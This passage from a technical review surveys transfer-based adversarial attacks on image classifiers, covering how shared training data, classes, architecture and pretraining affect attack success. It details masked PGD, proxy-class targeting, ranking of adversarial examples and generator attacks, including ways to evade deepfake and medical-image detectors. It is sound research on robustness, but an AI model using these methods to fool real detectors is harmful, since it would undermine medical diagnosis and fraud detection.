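On CIFAR-10, attacks did more damage when the models shared no training images than when they shared all of them. On CIFAR-100, attacks did more damage as the number of shared classes fell. On Mini-ImageNet, both correlations between overlap and attack success were positive, but success did not rise smoothly with overlap. Accuracy dropped by 35 points when the models shared half of the classes and 75% of the images, more than in any neighbouring setting.

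Shared images help by nearly the same amount on the two datasets with 100 classes. The evidence on shared classes is much weaker. Richards and colleagues say that the variation between runs is too small to explain the negative trend on CIFAR-100. But the correlation across the 25 settings is −0.31, and one at least that strong would appear about one time in eight if class overlap had no effect.

### Few shared classes and a single attempt

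Variance between runs followed a clearer pattern, and was higher on both CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet when the models shared few classes. A finer-grained experiment on a sample of ImageNet showed high variance when they shared 25 or fewer.

The likely reason is that some classes are easier to attack than others, so the result for a small set of classes depends heavily on which ones are drawn. Suppose the drop in accuracy averages 40 points across classes, with a standard deviation of 20. The standard deviation of the average drop is then about 14 points for two randomly chosen classes and about 3 points for 50. The surrogate's other classes add to the uncertainty. If they include a class similar to the true one, the attack may push the image towards that class, which the victim may not have.

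An attacker can rely on the average only if they can try many times. In the example, an attacker who needs a drop of at least 30 points would fall short about one time in four with two shared classes, and almost never with 50. Richards and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a single attempt has to plan for the low end of the range, even though the high end may be very good.

### Limits of the overlap experiments

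The perturbation budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, is very large for colour photographs. It is about 77/255, nearly five times the usual 16/255, and a person would easily notice the change. A budget that large can make up for weak gradient alignment, so overlap may matter more at 16/255 than it did in these experiments.

The shared architecture also favours the attacker. Richards and colleagues chose it as a pessimistic assumption for the defender, since many companies build on the same few networks. All the classes and images in each experiment also came from a single collection, so the models' training data never differed in camera, image style or labelling rules.

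The ImageNet results are a spot check at 2, 50 and 100 shared classes, with one run per setting, so they don't measure how much the outcome varies between runs. Richards and colleagues estimated that the full experiment would take 11,100 GPU hours.

They also offer no theory for the unexpected signs, but suggest that two poorly understood problems are mixed together, adversarial examples and inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. The choice of attack did not seem to account for the pattern either, since a momentum attack gave only small gains over PGD on Mini-ImageNet, and only in some settings. Surprisingly, adversarial training of both models could leave the victim worse off when the two models shared few classes.

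### Masked PGD

To make the outcome more predictable, Richards and colleagues designed an attack that depends less on any one of the surrogate's classes. The easiest way to make a surrogate misclassify a beagle may be to push the picture towards "basset hound", but this may achieve little against a victim that has no such class. Masked PGD sets a random selection of the surrogate's class outputs to zero before it computes the gradient. It does this with many different masks in each round and averages the resulting perturbations. In simplified form, with *M_j* for the *j*-th mask and *T* for the number of masks:

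$$\delta_{t+1} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\left\{\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta_t} L(M_j \odot f(x+\delta_t),\, y)\right)\right\}$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each output by its mask entry, which is 0 or 1. When a mask removes "basset hound", the gradient must lead away from "beagle" without using the "basset hound" output. Averaging over masks keeps the changes that many of the gradients share.

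On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, masking removed almost all of the variation linked to the number of shared classes. With masking, success rose with the proportion of shared images, as expected. The single ImageNet runs showed the same general trend with more scatter.

An attacker could use this to estimate their success in advance by training two models that share few classes and no images, then using masked PGD on one to attack the other. The resulting success rate is a cautious estimate for the real victim. Richards and colleagues describe it as a reliable lower bound that takes at least 20 times less work than testing every combination of overlaps. But the bound is empirical and holds only if the real victim resembles the model attacked in the trial, which an attacker who cannot query the victim has no way to check.

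Masking takes a lot of computation. Richards and colleagues used 100 masks in each of 250 rounds, or 25,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 1,000 for their plain attack. The masked experiments took about 3,700 GPU hours, while training all the CIFAR-100 models took 312.5 hours.

### Other tests with partly shared classes

In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues test attacks between models with different architectures and partly overlapping class lists, at the usual budget of 16/255. They built two datasets of 15 broad classes each from ImageNet. The datasets share ten classes but no images. The "bird" class, for example, contains magpies and jays in one dataset and robins and chickadees in the other.

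They attacked a DenseNet-121 victim using a ResNet-50 surrogate trained on either the victim's dataset or the other dataset. With a momentum attack on the surrogate's output, the change of dataset cut targeted success from 21.4% to 11.7%, but the victim's error rate rose slightly, from 33.5% to 37.8%. With their own feature-level attack, targeted success fell from 78.5% to 63.1%, while the error rate fell only from 81.8% to 77.0%. The mismatch made it harder to steer the victim to a chosen wrong class but did not make its mistakes much rarer. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10.

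The number of classes also affects transfer. A surrogate trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes reached 45.5% targeted success against a victim with 15 classes. In the opposite direction, a 15-class surrogate reached only about 12% against the 1,000-class victim, and a 20-class surrogate trained on a larger part of ImageNet reached about 24%. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that a surrogate trained on a simpler task learns less detailed features. A particular class is also harder to hit when the victim has 1,000 of them.

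In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) collected new images instead of dividing an existing dataset. They downloaded about two million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google, and trained surrogates on 2, 14 or 25 classes of them. They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into perturbations, to fool several surrogates at once. The victims were standard ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the average drop in the victims' accuracy, in percentage points. In the last column, the surrogates are also ImageNet classifiers, so they have the same classes and training data as the victims.

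| Surrogates | 14 downloaded classes | 25 downloaded classes | 1,000 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Surrogates trained on 25 downloaded classes did only 4 to 14 points less damage than surrogates that matched the victims, even though ten of those classes are not ImageNet classes. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that tests with shared data overestimate the threat. The table supports this conclusion, but it also shows that most of the damage remains without shared data. ImageNet's photographs also came from internet searches, so the two collections are probably similar in style.

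More classes generally helped the attacker, although the last row of the table is an exception. Each added class also added about 1,000 training images, so the number of classes and the amount of data rose together. The experiment therefore does not explain the odd correlations that Richards and colleagues reported.

### Targeted attacks with no shared class

A surrogate with no output for the target class can still be useful if one of its classes is similar enough to the target. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls the similar class a proxy class. For example, if the attacker wants the victim to output "snake" and the surrogate has a class for lizards but none for snakes, the lizard class can serve as the proxy. The attack has four steps.

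1. Send unaltered images from each of the surrogate's classes to the victim and record its answers. A victim with no lizard class may label many lizards "snake".
2. Choose a surrogate class that the victim often assigns to the target, in this case "lizard".
3. Take an image that the victim classifies correctly and alter it, within the budget, to look like a lizard to the surrogate.
4. Submit the altered image to the victim. The attack succeeds if the victim outputs "snake".

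The first step requires a few queries with unaltered images, and the attacker needs only the predicted label for each. This is slightly more access than the attacker had in the overlap experiments. Inkawhich and colleagues also found that the matches between classes were mostly intuitive and hardly changed with the victim's architecture, so an attacker might guess a good proxy without any queries.

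For the third step, they compared a momentum attack on the surrogate's output with a feature-level attack. The feature-level attack uses small classifiers trained to recognise the proxy class from the surrogate's internal layers. It alters the image until these classifiers recognise the proxy class at several depths, and also pushes the internal features away from those of the original image.

*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* reports three tests at 16/255. Two of them divide 30 broad ImageNet classes into 15 for the surrogates and 15 for the victims. In the easier test, both sides have some kind of dog, cat and vehicle. In the harder one, all the dogs are on the surrogates' side and all the cats and road vehicles are on the victims' side. Each success rate against a single victim in these two tests is based on about 3,300 images, according to the appendix. The third test uses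 ImageNet surrogates against victims trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The table shows some of the best and worst pairs, averaged over the victims.

| Test | Target class | Proxy class | Targeted success, output attack | Targeted success, feature-level attack | Any error, feature-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% | 75.4% |
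| Easier | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Easier | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% | 59.9% |
| Harder | Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% | 60.8% |
| Harder | Fungus | Fruit | 2.2% | 5.6% | 51.7% |
| Places365 | Campsite | Mountain tent | 2.0% | 59.5% | 88.9% |
| Places365 | Hot spring | Geyser | 0.1% | 6.6% | 83.7% |

The best results are comparable to those between models with identical classes, where Inkawhich and colleagues put some of the highest targeted success rates at about 50%. But a strong match between two classes does not guarantee success. Boats were among the best available proxies for large vehicles, yet the attack made the victim models predict "large vehicle" less often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes.

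Eight of the 20 target classes in the Places365 test also exist in ImageNet. The feature-level attack's targeted success averages about 44% for those eight and 26% for the other 12, which need a substitute from a different class. The total error rate falls only from about 89% to 84%, so here too the mismatch reduces the attacker's control over which class is predicted far more than the ability to cause errors.

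These averages are for pairs that Inkawhich and colleagues selected because the classes matched well, so they do not apply to an arbitrary target. Success also depends on the starting image. With lizards as the proxy for snakes, the attack succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. An attacker who can send more queries can raise the success rate. With monkeys as the proxy for mustelids, the family that includes weasels and otters, targeted success rose from 24% without further queries to 81% after 1,000. A query-based attack that started from scratch reached 30% with the same number of queries.

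### A target picture instead of a proxy class

*Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) removes the need for a proxy class. The attacker supplies a picture of the target, such as a particular species of bird, and a generator trained on ImageNet produces the perturbation. The generator learns to make the altered image resemble the target picture in the surrogate's internal features, so it doesn't need a name for the target class. The attacker also doesn't need to query the target model.

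Gonçalves and colleagues tested the method at 16/255 on victims trained on seven other datasets and averaged the results over all target classes. On the bird species, aircraft and car datasets, targeted success ranged from 4.8% to 21.1%. Random guessing among the 200 bird species would succeed 0.5% of the time. On three datasets with ten classes each, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time, the rates were 16% to 19% for house numbers, 9% to 13% for CIFAR-10 and 6% to 7% for STL-10, another set of everyday photographs. These rates are much lower than the best ones for proxy classes, but they cover every class instead of a selection of promising pairs. They did not test the proxy method for comparison.

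Gonçalves and colleagues also found that several earlier targeted attacks described as "cross-domain" relied on a surrogate trained on the victim's dataset. *Any Target Can be Offense* (2024) has a related problem. It trains a generator on 200 ImageNet classes and uses it to target the other 800, which are new to the generator but not to its surrogate, which had learned all 1,000. In their tests with a ResNet-50 surrogate, this generator made an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 predict the chosen class 23.1% of the time, but succeeded only about 1% of the time against victims trained on bird species. The success rate of their own method fell from 56.9% to between 8% and 11% in the same comparison.

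## Separating the effect of training data from that of architecture

A surrogate model built without knowledge of the target usually differs from it in training data, architecture and initial weights. If the surrogate's attacks succeed only 20% of the time, researchers can't tell from that figure alone which difference is responsible. They can find out by changing one thing at a time. They also have to test combinations, because a difference in training data may lower the success rate more when the architectures match than when they don't.

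*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports a small experiment that varied training data and layer sizes separately, using two halves of the MNIST digits. Networks A and B were trained on the same half but had different layer sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but was trained on the other half. With perturbations enlarged to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, adversarial examples built on A caused errors 98% of the time in B and 43% of the time in C. Random noise of the same size caused errors less than 3% of the time. Changing the training data therefore reduced transfer much more than changing the layer sizes did.

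Another result from the same experiment shows how unreliable such a small comparison is. Examples built on C caused errors 27% of the time in A, which had the same layer sizes as C, but 50% of the time in B, which differed from C in both layer sizes and training images. The experiment also had no pair of networks with the same training images and the same layer sizes, so it is impossible to tell how much of the examples' effect would have been lost anyway, since any two trained networks differ somewhat.

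### The random-seed baseline

Neural networks start training from random weights, so repeating the same training procedure produces a different model. To measure how this alone affects transfer, Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained one surrogate and 100 victims with the same architecture, training data and procedure, changing only the initial weights. This is about as closely as an attacker could match a victim without seeing its weights.

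For each of 1,000 handwritten digits, 100 adversarial examples were built on the surrogate. On average, an example fooled 8% of the victims and made 2% of the victims output the same wrong class as the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, with the convolutional network VGG-19, the averages were 36% and 23%.

These rates are low partly because the attack searches for points very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a slight shift in the victim's boundary is enough to undo the error. Stronger attacks transfer much better between seeds. *TREND* (2020) trained ten copies of each network from different seeds, and in one ResNet-18 setting, 8,166 ± 104 adversarial CIFAR-10 images transferred. The total barely changed with the seed, although it did change with the optimiser.

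A stable total does not make individual examples predictable. To test this, Katzir and Elovici trained a second CIFAR-10 surrogate from another seed and repeated the attack with identical settings. In 80% of cases, the two surrogates' matching examples either both fooled the victim or both failed. Many of these agreements were examples that fooled no victim. Among examples that fooled at least one, agreement fell to 27%, a large drop even though excluding shared failures is bound to lower the figure.

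Testing adversarial examples on a different type of model from the target is not much help in predicting which ones will transfer. When Katzir and Elovici replaced their 100 target neural networks for digit classification with 100 random forests, the average success rate rose from 8% to 74%, but the correlation between an example's success on the networks and its success on the forests was only 0.24.

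They conclude that nobody can practically predict whether a given example will fool a given victim model without access to that model's parameters, and that the threat to real systems is much smaller than commonly believed. Their example is someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition, for whom even an 80% chance of success is too low. This argument depends on the attacker needing near certainty, but someone who sends thousands of spam emails can accept an 8% success rate.

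The claim about prediction is also too strong if the attacker can train more surrogates. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, began with a similar baseline. They used two ResNet-50 models of identical design, both trained on ImageNet, and a very small budget of 1/255. The attack succeeded on 98% of images on the surrogate and on about 20% on the victim. They then used additional surrogates to rank the finished examples by the score

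$$S(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p_j(y \mid x')\bigr)$$

where *p_j* is the confidence of the *j*-th extra surrogate in the true class *y*. If three extra surrogates give the true class 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the example scores 0.8. If they give it 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, it scores 0.4, and the attacker should choose the first example.

Levy and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and road signs, with five architectures and three extra surrogates. The victim's architecture nearly always differed from all of the attacker's. The few highest-ranked examples often succeeded almost every time, close to the best that any ranking could achieve. In Katzir and Elovici's data, success varied much less between different perturbations of one image than between images, which may explain why an attacker gains so much from being free to choose the image. However, the method assumes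 that all the models' training data come from the same distribution, and an attacker facing a data gap cannot rely on this.

### Architecture with the data held fixed

The largest comparison of architectures keeps the training set constant. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) tests 69 ImageNet classifiers on one another's adversarial examples, with perturbations limited to 8/255. All the models have an accuracy between 79% and 83%, and none used extra training data. For each pair, the paper measures how often each model's adversarial examples fool the other, using only images that both models originally classified correctly, and treats a high rate as a sign that the models are similar.

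They then described each model by 13 design choices and estimated how much each choice contributed to similarity. The basic type of network mattered most, whether convolutional, transformer or MLP-Mixer. An MLP-Mixer is built from simple fully connected layers. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as the choice of activation function or the presence of attention layers. An attacker who has the victim's data, but knows only that its architecture is a transformer, can therefore narrow the search for a surrogate.

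A shared architecture does not guarantee transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares two ResNet-50 models, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, across seven attacks. Examples built on the ordinary model fooled the robust one at most 2.2% of the time, even though each attack fooled the ordinary model at least 94.2% of the time. Examples built on the robust model fooled the ordinary one at most 6.4% of the time. This partly reflects weak attacks, since even the best of them fooled the robust model itself only 32.2% of the time.

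### The DUMB scheme

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) proposed a systematic way to vary data and architecture together. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance, where balance is the proportion of training examples in each class. The surrogate and victim either match or differ on each of these three, which gives eight cases.

| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance |
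|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different |

They collected photographs for three two-class tasks: bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, and men or women. Each task had one dataset from Bing's image search and one from Google's, with 10,000 pictures in each after cleaning. On each dataset, they trained three convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, with the smaller class making up 50%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the training images, which produced 72 models in total. They then ran 12,960 tests using seven optimised attacks and six simple image edits, such as blurring or adding a black box.

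Architecture had the clearest effect. The optimised attacks did best in C1, C2, C5 and C6, where the architectures match, and nearly failed in the other four. The best attack, the only one designed for transfer, came close to a 100% success rate in four of the eight cases when telling men from women was the task. The simple edits beat the optimised attacks in 24% of comparisons for bicycles and for cats and dogs, and in 30% for men and women. Most of these wins came when the architectures differed.

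The effect of class balance depends mainly on the victim's training data. When only 20% of the victim's training images showed the smaller class, attacks that disguised images of that class as the larger one worked well whatever the surrogate's balance. Disguising images of the larger class as the smaller one was extremely hard. A malware detector trained mostly on harmless programs could therefore be at a disadvantage, because the attacker wants to disguise malware, which is the smaller class.

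The evidence on dataset source is the weakest of the three. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from models trained on Bing data against models trained on Google data with attacks in the opposite direction, and found a statistically significant difference. But the attacker and target use different sources in both directions, so this comparison doesn't measure how much a difference in source weakens the attack.

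Two features of the design probably exaggerate the importance of architecture. First, there was only one model for each combination, so the surrogate and the victim in C1 are the same model. C1 is therefore a white-box attack and doesn't measure transfer between models that differ only in random seed. Second, Alecci and colleagues describe the training as fine-tuning, which suggests that models with the same architecture started from the same public weights. If so, they also shared their pretraining. The perturbation budget could also be as large as the 0.3 that Richards and colleagues used, which may have hidden some of the effect of the training data.

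### Medical images and shared pretraining

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of training data, architecture and pretraining in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They used photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, and split each collection's development images in half by patient. The architectures were Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, both convolutional. The perturbation budget was small, equivalent to about 2.5/255, because larger changes became visible.

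They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which for a two-class model is the probability that it rates a random diseased image as more likely to be diseased than a random healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A lower AUC means a stronger attack, and a model below 0.5 tends to rank the images the wrong way round. The following results are for models that started from random weights, and are averaged over two attacks and both architectures.

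| Surrogate compared with victim | Retina | Chest | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Other architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other architecture, other images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The pairs with the same architecture and the same training images differ only in their random starting weights, so this experiment includes the baseline that the DUMB tests lack. For the retinal images, changing the training images weakened the attack about as much as changing the architecture, and the two effects roughly added up. For the other two collections, architecture mattered more, and changing the images weakened the attack considerably if the architectures matched but hardly at all if they already differed. For chest X-rays, changing the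 images raised the victim's AUC by 0.08 when the architectures matched and by 0.01 when they differed.

The amount of training data also affected transfer. Halving the surrogate's set of retinal images, which was separate from the victim's, raised the victim's AUC under attack from 0.56 to 0.75, even though both models had the same architecture. The effect was much smaller for chest X-rays and absent for lymph nodes.

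Pretraining on ImageNet had a larger effect. When both retina models started from ImageNet weights, the attack reduced the victim's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning the victim gave practically every healthy eye a higher disease score than every diseased one. The AUC still fell to 0.24 when the two models had different architectures. When only the victim was pretrained, the AUC stayed at 0.80 or above. Models with different architectures cannot start from the same weights, so they must also have kept similar features from ImageNet.

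The effect was weaker for chest X-rays and reversed for lymph nodes, where attacks between pretrained models were less effective than attacks between randomly initialized ones. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that the effect was stronger where pretraining improved accuracy more. Pretraining helped the retina models most, the chest models a little and the lymph-node models not at all. A network that benefits more from pretraining probably retains more of it, though three datasets are few to base a general rule on.

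Shared pretraining can also remove much of the protection that a private dataset provides. In another test, the victim was trained on 3,906 retinal images and the surrogate on 39,028 others. The attack barely affected a victim started from random weights, but that model was already poor, with an AUC of 0.61. The pretrained victim had an AUC of 0.88, which fell to 0.13 under attack from a pretrained surrogate with the same architecture and to 0.45 under attack from one with the other architecture. For chest X-rays and lymph nodes, the AUC of the pretrained victims fell by at most 0.11.

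All the differences in data here lie within a single collection, so a gap between hospitals could cost the attacker more.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

The most thorough separation of these factors comes from detectors of manipulated faces. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained a detector for every combination of three factors:

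- The backbone, or main network, had six versions: the convolutional ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4, and the transformers DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.
- Pretraining used either ImageNet or a face-recognition task.
- The manipulated training images showed swapped faces, altered expressions and movements (reenactment), wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four kinds.

This gives 60 detectors and 3,540 ordered pairs of different models. The attacker tried to make a manipulated image pass as real, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Mamede and colleagues used 2,000 manipulated images and measured success only on those that the target model had detected before the attack.

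The experiments compared two attacks. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. CW-EOT, a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, searches for a change that crosses the surrogate's decision threshold by a margin and still works when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or covered in noise. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the surrogates, so any failure to transfer does not come from a failure to attack the surrogate.

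Simple averages would mix the effects of the three factors, so Mamede and colleagues used matched comparisons. For example, one combination pairs surrogates pretrained on ImageNet and trained on swapped faces with victims pretrained on face recognition and trained on edited faces. Six backbones on each side give 36 pairs, six with the same backbone and 30 with different ones. The difference between the two groups' average success rates estimates the effect of a shared backbone for this combination. The overall effect is the average of these differences across all 90 usable combinations. The table shows each factor's effect in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval.

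| Shared by surrogate and victim | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | CW-EOT minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) | −8.86 (−11.34 to −6.37) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) | 11.86 (7.03 to 16.70) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) | 15.84 (11.92 to 19.76) |
| Architecture family, different backbone | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) | 3.39 (−0.34 to 7.11) |

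Every kind of match between the attacker's model and the target helped the attacker, but which kind mattered most depended on the attack. A shared backbone mattered about seven times as much as shared training data under AutoAttack, but less than shared data under CW-EOT. A researcher who used only AutoAttack would have concluded that a difference in training data hardly matters. Smaller experiments used different attacks, which may help explain why they disagree about whether data or architecture matters more.

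Mamede and colleagues suggest that models with the same backbone respond similarly to small local changes, while models trained on the same data learn similar cues even if their designs differ. They did not measure gradients or internal features to test this. The two attacks also differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot show whether the random transformations, the margin or something else makes CW-EOT more sensitive to data.

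Identical starting weights are unlikely to explain the whole effect of pretraining, because 750 of the 870 combinations behind that estimate pair different backbones, which cannot share weights. As with the retina models, networks of different designs seem to learn something in common during pretraining and retain it through further training.

Overlapping training data did not always help attacks transfer. Under CW-EOT, attacks between detectors trained on all four manipulations and those trained only on swapped, reenacted or synthetic faces had an average success rate of 24% to 34%. The rate was only 13% to 14% between the four-manipulation detectors and those trained only on edited faces, even though the larger training set included all the edited faces. These averages are not adjusted for other differences, which may contribute.

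The main pattern held when Mamede and colleagues removed any one backbone or training set and repeated the analysis. They found no clear evidence that transformers, face-recognition models or models trained on all manipulations made better surrogates in general. However, they trained each detector from only one seed, so this study also lacks a random-seed baseline. All 60 detectors also trained on the same real photographs, and only the manipulated ones varied. The estimated effect of training data may therefore be lower than it would be for two detectors with no training images in common.

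### The best surrogate for each image

An attacker who picked one of the other 59 detectors at random as a surrogate would expect to succeed 7.21% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT, the averages over all possible surrogates. Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one surrogate in a pool produced a successful version of the image. They call this measure an oracle because the attacker would have to know which version will work.

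The average success rate and the best-surrogate rate can differ widely. If five surrogates each fool the victim on two of ten images, the average success rate is 20%. The best-surrogate rate is also 20% if they all succeed on the same two images, but it is 100% if each succeeds on a different two.

| Surrogates considered | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all other detectors | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
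| Best of all other detectors | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |
| Best of a restricted pool | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |

The restricted pool excludes every surrogate with the victim's exact backbone and every surrogate whose training data include all of the victim's manipulated images. For a victim trained on one kind of manipulation, this leaves five backbones, two kinds of pretraining and three other kinds of manipulation, or 30 surrogates. With two attacks, there are 60 altered versions of each image. If each version had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 70% of images. Real successes tend to fall on the same images, because some are easier to attack than others, but the calculation shows how attacks that mostly fail can together reach a rate of 64.48%.

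The 64.48% is an upper bound because the choice of version depends on the victim's own answers. An attacker with only one attempt has to choose beforehand and cannot expect to pick the right version every time. Submitting the versions one after another could reach the full rate, but might take up to 60 submissions for one image. The bound applies only to this pool of detectors and these two attacks, so a larger pool or a better attack could exceed it.

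Surrogates in the restricted pool can have the same pretraining as the victim, which was the most helpful kind of match under CW-EOT, and they learned from the same real photographs. The pool therefore also does not represent an attacker who knows nothing about the victim. The figure does show, however, that a low average success rate is poor evidence of a robust victim.

An attacker who gets no feedback might recover part of the difference by ranking the 60 versions with spare surrogates, as Levy and colleagues did. Their rankings worked for models trained on the same collection of images, but Mamede and colleagues did not test whether ranking would still pick the right version when the detectors' training data differ.

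## Attacks carried from one image domain to another

In the previous experiments, the surrogates were trained on the same kind of image as the deepfake detectors and medical classifiers they were used to attack. The mismatch is larger when the surrogate and target come from different domains. A domain is a kind of image with its own typical subjects and appearance, such as everyday photographs, paintings, chest X-rays or close-ups of birds. Domains can differ in colour, contrast, resolution and level of detail, and classifiers built for different domains seldom share any classes.

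Most attacks in this research start from ImageNet, because anyone can download its 1.2 million training photographs and many classifiers trained on them. At a perturbation budget of 10/255, the strongest attack built on a single ImageNet surrogate cuts the accuracy of bird, car and aircraft classifiers by about three quarters, but similar attacks barely affect a house-number classifier.

### Attack generators

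The sign-gradient attack computes each adversarial image from scratch. In a generator attack, the attacker does most of the computation in advance by training a neural network, the generator, to turn any image into an adversarial one. Training repeats five steps.

1. Feed a batch of ordinary images to the generator, which outputs an altered version of each.
2. Clip every pixel value to within ε of the original.
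3. Run the original and altered images through the surrogate, whose weights stay frozen.
4. Compute a loss that measures how much the alteration has changed the surrogate's output or its internal features.
5. Trace the gradient of this loss back through the surrogate to the generator, and update only the generator's weights.

In symbols, with *G* for the generator and θ for its weights:

$$x' = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{G_\theta(x)\right\}, \qquad \theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[D\bigl(f_s(x'), f_s(x)\bigr)\right]$$

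where *D* measures the difference between the surrogate's responses to the two images. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate and can alter each new image in a single pass. The generator also has to work on a whole collection of images with one set of weights, so it has less room to exploit the quirks of any one image. It can still overfit to the surrogate.

### Two meanings of "cross-domain"

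A generator attack involves three sets of training images, one each for the generator, the surrogate and the victim. Researchers use "cross-domain" for two different kinds of mismatch among these sets.

| What differs | Generator's images | Surrogate's data | Victim's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the generator's images | Paintings | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| The surrogate's and victim's data | ImageNet | ImageNet | Bird species |

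An attacker who trains a generator on paintings, using an ImageNet surrogate to attack an ImageNet victim, still has a model with the victim's classes and training data, whereas an attacker who has only ImageNet models and wants to fool a bird classifier has no model with that classifier's classes or training data. Gonçalves and colleagues found the same ambiguity in targeted attacks.

### The 99% result

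Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known figure in this field, a success rate of up to about 99% at a budget of 10/255, in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics images, 10,000 chest X-rays or the ImageNet photographs. They measured success by the fooling rate, which is the share of all test images, including those the target model had already misclassified, on which the attack changes the predicted label.

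Their main technical change was a "relativistic" loss, which compares the surrogate's scores for the altered image with its scores for the original. With *a* for the original scores, *a*′ for the new ones and *y* for the true class, the generator maximises

$$-\log\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}}$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the surrogate scores the true class 5 and the other class 1. After the alteration, the scores are 3 and 2. The ordinary loss uses only the new scores, and its gradient with respect to the true class's score has a size of 0.27. The relativistic loss uses the changes in the scores, −2 and +1, and the corresponding gradient has a size of 0.95, so the generator gets a stronger signal. With paintings and a ResNet-152 surrogate, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on DenseNet-121 from 66.5% to 75.2%.

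The rates near 99% all come from ImageNet surrogates attacking ImageNet classifiers. A generator trained on paintings with VGG-16 as its surrogate reached 99.6% on VGG-16 itself (a white-box result), 99.0% on the closely related VGG-19, and 47.9% on ResNet-152. These results show that the generator can learn from images unlike those it later alters, but not that an attack can transfer from a surrogate trained on one domain to a target trained on another.

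Naseer and colleagues tested that separately, using ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the surrogate. The victims were again ImageNet classifiers. The table gives fooling rates at 10/255, with random noise for comparison.

| Generator's images | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
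| Paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

When both the generator and the surrogate were trained on X-rays, the attack beat random noise by 17 percentage points on VGG-19 but by only about 4 on the other two target models. ResNet-50's accuracy was 67.7% under the attack and 70.7% under noise. Training on paintings and comics worked better, perhaps because they look more like the photographs being attacked. Sharing an architecture with the surrogate did not visibly help the attack, since DenseNet-121, the target that shared it, was the hardest to fool.

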